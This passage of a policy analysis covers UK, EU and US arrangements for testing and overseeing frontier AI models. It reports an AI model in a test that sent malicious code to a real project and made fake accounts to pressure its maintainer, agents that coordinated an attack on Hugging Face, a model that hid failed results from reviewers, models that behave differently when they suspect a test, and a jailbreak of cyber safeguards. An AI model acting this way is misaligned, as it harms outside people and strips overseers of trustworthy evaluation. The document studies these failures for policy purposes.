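
None of this would stop a release. The procurement law can keep the model out of a ministry, but anyone else could still use it. Laws against chemical and biological weapons let the police act against a person who tries to make one, which may be too late if they have already learned how from the model. Regulation at the point of use is poorly suited to this danger because the users it most needs to stop intend to break the law.

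The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie urges the government to keep that promise. In a Lords debate in January 2026, a peer complained that ministers had stalled and that companies did not know what rules to expect (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

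### The July 2026 test that reached a real software project

In July 2026, one of AISI's own cybersecurity tests caused an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

AISI had run the test with the model's cyber safeguards off and its internet access on. Testers often remove safeguards to learn what a model could do for someone who had defeated them, and internet access makes a test more realistic. Together, however, these choices left little except the model's own restraint to keep it out of other people's computers. Developers cannot guarantee that restraint, and measuring it is part of AISI's job.

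The incident counts against AISI's competence at containment, the most basic precaution in this kind of work. AISI's response was more impressive. It replayed the scenario many times and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When AISI asked the model separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful, so a tester that relied on the model's stated views would have been misled. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better results may partly reflect how they behave when they recognise a test.

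Developers with far larger resources have had worse failures. In the same month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another coordinated during an evaluation, and about 700 of them took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post. These cases strengthen the argument for outside checks on containment, which AISI's own laboratory also needs.

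### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors sent the prime minister a four-page warning, published the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models at an accelerating rate. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI with no human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months".

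The danger, in their account, is that two trends could meet. AI systems would do more of the work of developing AI, which would speed it up, while people became less able to monitor those systems. Several of the figures in the letter bear on one trend or the other:

| What the figure describes | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research and development led by AI | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Anthropic |
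| AI work that an OpenAI researcher directs in one working day | Almost six eight-hour days, up from half a day early in the year | OpenAI |
| Speed at which models improve, compared with before | About double | METR, an independent evaluator |
| Test runs in which GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test | 85% | AISI |
| Known violations GPT-6.2 Astra missed when checking another model | 19%, or 51% when it could read the other model's reasoning | AISI |

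The figures on oversight are more worrying for a testing institute, because a safety test is valid only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. If a model usually suspects that it is being tested, good behaviour may show that it is safe or only that it has recognised the test. AISI had tried to disguise its tests, according to ai-monitor. A failed test is still informative, because a model that misbehaves when it suspects it is being tested may well misbehave elsewhere. AISI can therefore give reasons for refusing a model more confidently than reasons for approving one.

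GPT-6.2 Astra also hid failed results from reviewers, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). It was poor at checking another model, and did much worse when it could see that model's reasoning, which should have helped. This may be because it accepted the other model's justifications. This weakness matters because companies increasingly need AI to supervise AI. On Anthropic's internal platform, about 30,000 agents work at the same time. An automated monitor flags about 100,000 records of their work, and people read about 50 of those.

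AISI published more of this work on 2 December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

The directors also told Burnham how fast AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks was growing. AISI measures this by the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete on its own. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, that length had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five. This raised the yearly growth from almost threefold to more than fivefold. The strongest models released since February have improved faster still.

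The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They stated more firmly that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, explains that some of the uncertainty arises because people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and because progress could slow down as well as speed up.

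The letter warned about the direction of a whole industry rather than advising against a particular model. It went further than most advisers do in public, but Burnham decided to publish it. AISI has no equivalent of the Dutch law that makes local audit reports public, so a prime minister who disliked the letter's conclusions could have kept them private.

### Burnham's response

Burnham presented the letter to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November and said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called for international agreement on four guardrails:

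- People can control AI, see when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

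The prime minister responded quickly and seriously to the technical advice, changing his diary, his international agenda and the structure of his cabinet within days. But he asked companies to cooperate and did not announce a law to compel them. The cybersecurity bill he promoted that day will make essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers report serious attacks within 24 hours. It strengthens the defences of organisations that AI might attack, but does not control the AI itself.

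A good reason to start with an international agreement is that the leading companies are mostly American, but waiting for one is risky. The G20 leaders do not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham himself said the world could not wait that long to act.

### The argument over legal powers

Parliament and outside researchers had been pressing for those powers for months. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel companies to provide models for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute praised AISI's technical capacity but found that AISI depended on companies' cooperation and was disconnected from regulators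 who might act on its findings.

The Commons business committee took up the subject that autumn. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director that the institute had left a July request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs were away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI gave evidence on 13 October, as did former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns and representatives of four large AI companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

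Five weeks later the committee published its conclusions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British law and practice. AISI's work already touches some of them, but it cannot close most of them by itself:

| Gap the committee identified | What AISI can do about it now |
|---|---|
| No definition of the harms and acceptable risks | Measure what models can do, but not decide how much danger is too much |
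| No statutory power to get access to models | Ask the company |
| Too little independent checking of safety claims | Test the models that companies share |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Advise, if the company tells it what is happening |
| No required safety evidence before release | Supply evidence, if the company wants a test |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents | Learn of incidents from companies that choose to report them |
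| No power to stop | Warn the company and ministers |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Measure how capable freely downloadable models are |
| Unclear liability and redress | Nothing directly |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Nothing directly |

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The AI Security Institute found that two recent models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Advice about a closed model may therefore be useful only for a short time, because a model that nobody controls could soon have a similar ability.

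The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI. Ministers defend the present arrangement, saying that close collaboration with companies lets AISI share information and reduce risks. They have a point, because companies have shown AISI unreleased models and told its staff how they develop them. A company that expected AISI to use this information against it might hand over only what the law required.

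A separate regulator would protect some of this trust, because AISI's engineers could go on working with a company's engineers while other officials enforced the rules. But the company would still know that a bad test result could reach the regulator. If the regulator could not use AISI's results, it would need its own testers, and Britain would have two public bodies competing for the same few specialists.

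The American request in September weakens the case for relying on companies' goodwill. Anthropic may have wanted to keep working with AISI, but it put its own government's wishes first. A British law requiring companies to submit models before selling them in Britain would not have applied, because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Even a power to ban a model in Britain would not protect the country from an attacker who used it elsewhere.

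British powers would have most effect on work done in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. They could also let officials act when a company wants to sell there but has ignored a serious finding. The voluntary system does not provide for that case, which Parliament put to Narayan in January. According to ai-monitor, companies use their strongest models internally for months before any state tester sees them, so a law that applied only from release would miss much of what worried AISI's directors.

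### The EU's expert panel and its power to restrict models

The EU ties expert advice more closely to legal power. Under its *AI Act* (2024), a scientific panel of independent experts can send the European Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents from the company and evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may include the source code.

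If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

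The panel resembles the UK National Screening Committee more than AISI. Its members are outside experts who give advice, and it has no testing laboratory of its own. Its alerts do not bind the Commission, which decides whether to open an evaluation. But they give the experts a recognised way to tell an institution with the power to act that a model is too dangerous. AISI has to find its own way to raise such a concern, through a private report to the company, a briefing for officials or a letter to the prime minister.

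The EU's AI Act has gaps too. It generally does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have little power over a model that a company uses only internally. It is also too early to know whether the Commission would restrict a leading American model if the company's lawyers and probably the American government opposed it. The size of the European market gives the Commission a better chance of doing so than Britain would have alone.

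### Decisions outside AISI's work

Even with every power the Commons committee wants it to have, AISI would have little to say about most of the systems governments use to make decisions about people. It mainly studies cyberattacks, weapons, safeguards, and models that evade human control. The Home Office went to the National Physical Laboratory when it wanted an outside check on software that estimates asylum seekers' ages.

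A wider remit for AISI would not be enough, because testing a model cannot show whether it should assess benefit claims. That depends on the claimants, the accuracy of the department's records, benefits law and what happens to people the model misjudges. A model could pass all of AISI's tests and still be useless for assessing claims. An institute that tests frontier models would also have had no interest in Rotterdam's fraud model.

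Some of AISI's findings would help a department decide whether an AI use should go ahead. For example, an office planning to have one AI system handle visa applications and another check its work should know that a leading model missed about half of the known violations when it could read the other model's reasoning. But AISI has no duty to examine the office's plan, and its 2025 remit moved its focus away from bias, one of the main dangers in that kind of system.

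In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined discrimination, the obligations of public bodies and the limits of human oversight in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). Until such a body exists, a British welfare or visa office that wants to automate a decision has to rely on its own scientific adviser and lawyers to judge the plan, and on auditors, regulators and courts to catch what they miss.

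## The US testing centre and the 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models three days after their release. British ministers have no clear power to do the same. The department also runs the American counterpart of AISI, a small centre that tests frontier models, but the centre did not make the decision and its tests seem to have had little influence on it.

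### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the centre as the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In 2024 it made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and ran a joint pre-deployment test with AISI. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. In 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

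NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's remit. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of what their models can do, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses models from rival countries. But it is industry's main point of contact in government too, and must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, so it looks for faults in American companies' products while defending those companies against foreign regulators.

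In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the government said it had renegotiated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let the government test models before and after release. The centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that federal agencies want to buy, which is the closest it comes to judging the government's own uses of AI.

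No law obliges a company or another part of government to act on what the centre finds.

### Money and staff compared with AISI

Published comparisons put the centre's budget at between a tenth and a sixth of AISI's, and they differ mainly because of a loan.

| Source | US money counted | Comparison with AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* | About $15 million | AISI has almost six times as much |
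| ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story | $10 million | About one-eighth |
| Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* | $10 million | Roughly one-tenth |

Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. The centre also has a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. Transformer counts half of the loan in 2026, for a total of $15 million, and the other two estimates leave it out. Six times $15 million is $90 million, about the value of AISI's £66 million a year. Without the loan, the centre's budget is about one-ninth of AISI's, between the other two estimates. The yearly grant is the better guide to what the centre can plan on, because the loan will run out.

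AISI also has more than three times as many staff. The American centre has some very good people, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's language models. But when Transformer read the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6 and with Mythos and Fable, it found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI and none credited to the American centre. This fits the difference in size, but it is only suggestive, because companies choose what to publish and the centre may have reported some findings privately.

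### How the government stopped two models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

At 5.21 pm Washington time on the Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Lutnick. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that a particular product now needs an export licence. Anthropic would need a licence before it let any foreign national use either model. This included foreigners inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, because American law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as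 an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had not made the letter public when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined its legal basis.

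Most of what the public knows about the reason for the withdrawal comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. With the right prompts, Fable would identify weaknesses in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

Anthropic replied that this added nothing to what attackers already had. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and says all of them could do it. If that is right, withdrawing Fable took no ability away from anyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, though, and the government has published no evidence to contradict it.

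The risk of further bypasses is a better argument for the government's action than the one exploit. Somebody found the first bypass within days of the release, and nobody could be sure how much more of the model's ability a second would unlock. Anthropic itself expects people to eventually find jailbreaks that defeat a model's cyber safeguards across the board. Withdrawing a model first and investigating afterwards limits the damage if its safeguards turn out to be weak. This argument applies better to Fable than to Mythos, which only selected partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass.

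The department lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it had assessed the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach the wrong people. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

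### Who decided, and what the tests counted for

The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle for influence around the president. Officials who reportedly weighed in included Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, several White House staff and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control office. Chris Fall, the centre's director, is not on that list, but he was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday.

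Kessler told a House committee in July that the action had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). His bureau and the centre are both part of the Commerce Department, which had said in 2025 that the two would work together regularly.

The centre had evidence to offer. Anthropic says the US government and AISI helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, though its statement does not name the American office. The centre also seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown. Afterwards it tested the old safeguards and the new filter, and its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic.

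That verdict is awkward for the department because it covers the old safeguards, whose weakness had apparently justified the order. It is also second-hand, because it comes from Anthropic's summary. The centre has not published its tests of Fable, so outsiders cannot see what it tried, how often it succeeded or whether Anthropic has summarised the findings fairly.

The tests may have mattered more in restoring the models than in stopping them. By then the government was working with Anthropic on the new filter, and the centre's approval would have made it easier for the government to back down. But when Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited the export bureau's evaluation, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Transformer also reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had pressed the department to reopen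 access.

Hostility to Anthropic could have played a part, since the administration had already designated the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use. But it is not the whole explanation, because the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer before approving it.

Members of Congress objected mainly to the method. In an 18 June letter, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) called the order a significant new use of powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Five Democratic senators asked in August what the current policy was on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a law that set out a process "grounded in technical facts".

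### Two directors gone in four months

The centre was poorly placed to insist on being heard. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he took over. Burns was a well-regarded researcher who had come from Anthropic, and Transformer reports that he was removed partly because of dislike of the company.

Fall replaced him but left in July after about three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes this as a resignation. In a letter to Lutnick, however, the Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026) cites reports that the White House had ousted both men, and asks why. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his existing job. The centre still had no permanent director in November, and ABC News reported that other staff had left too.

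The Commerce Department had also deleted the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in the same month it announced them. It gave no explanation.

### What the centre stopped publishing

On 9 June, the day Anthropic released its two models, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. According to the Journal's account, as summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause would last while officials implemented a new executive order, and the centre would keep testing models privately.

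Later descriptions of the halt are broader than the record supports. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". But NIST's own list of the centre's news shows several publications after June:

| Type of work | What happened after the June halt |
|---|---|
| Chinese models' abilities | Reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
| Censorship and propaganda in Chinese models | Missing from the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 |
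| American models | No report on any of them |
| American models' scores, as a comparison | Still in the reports on Chinese models |
| Guidance on how to test models | New drafts, one of them open for comment until February 2027 |
| Private testing | Continued |

The first of these reports, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so it came out more than five weeks after the halt. Either the order never covered Chinese models or officials soon made an exception for them.

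The last full tests of American models in their own right on the centre's list are from its 2024 work with AISI. Every single-model assessment since the centre was renamed in 2025 has been of a Chinese model. The June order may therefore have blocked reports that the centre was preparing, but it did not interrupt a regular series on American models.

The other is the work on censorship. Trump's AI Action Plan had told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. Khanna complained that the latest reports left this out. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers capabilities, security and safeguards, and the one on Kimi K3 covers only cyberattacks. The centre could have run out of time on Kimi K3, which it tested within a week of the model's release. That explanation is less convincing for GLM-5.2, whose report runs to 21 pages.

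Even Budd, a Republican senator, wanted the halt reversed. In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, he asked them to allow publication where possible and pointed out that the centre's work on Chinese models helped American businesses avoid unsafe ones (Budd, 2026).

### Public findings on Chinese and American models

The centre's reports on Chinese models are detailed. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December. The model refused most of the openly malicious requests, but it never refused when testers asked it to write working attacks on flaws in the Chrome browser's code.

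The centre and AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

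These reports include American models only for comparison, but the results also show how capable those models are. On the Chrome test, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. Testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards for this test. The most dangerous abilities in the reports therefore belong to American models, and the public's protection depends heavily on safeguards that the centre has said much less about. The centre did check the safeguards of four American models for the GLM-5.2 report, and found that they blocked more sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2's did. For Fable 5, the public has only Anthropic's account of what the centre thought.

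Part of this imbalance has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download the weights of GLM-5.2, and the centre ran the model on its own servers without asking its developer, Z.ai. It relies on voluntary agreements to test American companies' models, and a damaging report might endanger those agreements. But AISI faces the same constraint and still publishes results on American models.

The imbalance also suits the administration, which wants to show that American AI is ahead. There is no sign that this interest has corrupted the work on Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report disputes the developer's claims about coding, but also says that none of the publicly available attacks hijacked the model and calls it probably the most capable downloadable model of its time. The risk comes from which models the centre reports on, because its readers will learn far more about the faults of foreign models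 than of American ones.

### Staff reporting to the White House

In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre formally remained part of the Commerce Department.

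Critics fear political control and told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Another reading is that the centre will gain influence and perhaps money. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes decisions about AI.

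The June episode partly supports the second reading. The centre knew more about Fable than most of the people deciding what to do about it, but seems to have had little say. Being closer to the president might have helped, much as AISI benefits from having a chief technology officer who also advises the prime minister.

Access would be more useful if the centre could also publish its own findings. The three officials are due to report to Cairncross, who was among those who told the centre to stop publishing. No statute protects its role, and the White House has already removed one director. If the staff gave unwelcome advice in private and their superiors ignored it, the public would probably never know. If the centre resumed publishing, including on American models, that would be the clearest evidence that it had kept its independence after the move.

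### The voluntary testing framework

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created the process that the halt in publication was meant to make room for. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency build secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that exceeds a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer, which may refuse, for access up to 30 days before it gives the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

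The NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake, and that the order sets no public criteria for trusted partners. She proposes that research centres already doing secret work for the Defense Department check the tests, and that NIST publish the criteria. This would take longer, but those centres have secure buildings and do not depend on the developers for money.

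The testing centre's role is unclear. Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned work the centre was already doing to a new group. According to Reuters, the centre now has a role in the framework. The remit on NIST's website still limits the centre to leading unclassified evaluations, so it cannot lead the classified ones.

The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on the delay. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information. Trump had asked the leading companies in September to agree to a voluntary safety pact and practise "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

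After the June episode, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant" amount of computing power for government research. A centre with a budget of $10 million a year has good reason to accept. But the more a tester relies on a developer's computers and engineers, the harder it becomes to give that developer an unfavourable result.

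### Proposals to strengthen the centre

Congress and outside groups have several plans for the centre:

| Proposal | Money per year | Where the centre would sit | What it could newly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill | $20 million | In NIST, pending a study of moving it | Little, but its present tasks would be in law |
| Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | $100 million | In the Commerce Department, outside NIST | License the auditors that developers would have to hire |
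| "CAISI+", a Federation of American Scientists memo | $67–155 million, after $155–275 million to set up | In the Commerce Department | Warn the president directly of serious threats |

The first bill is the most modest and has advanced furthest. The House science committee worked through it in late June 2026. Members had wanted more money, but a procedural rule kept them to the $20 million ceiling that House appropriators had set. That amount would double the centre's yearly grant but leave it with less than a quarter of AISI's budget.

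The Great American AI Act would require developers to hire a licensed auditor, although they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft stalled over a section that would override state AI laws, because most Democrats thought the section was too broad. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department). They argue that the Commerce Department exists to promote business, which can conflict with safety. The Energy Department also has national security laboratories and its own supercomputers. But a move would disrupt a small team, and the War Department is a poor place for an independent judge of AI companies while the department is in court with one of them.

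These plans are meant to make the centre harder to ignore, but none would give it power to stop a release. CAISI+ comes closest, since its director would by law become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, and the White House would study whether the centre needs powers to demand models and incident reports. The White House now wants the centre's officials to be that close to the president, but CAISI+ would also give the director a legal right to be heard.

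Putting the centre into law would stop a minister from quietly closing it, though a statute did not save the Office of Technology Assessment once Congress stopped funding it. Legal status would also have changed little in June, because the export bureau could still have acted without asking the centre. A short additional clause could require the Commerce Department to obtain the centre's written assessment within days of stopping a model, and to publish as much of it as is safe. The government could still act overnight in an emergency, but would soon have to show whether its own testers agreed.

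Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends, in early January 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.
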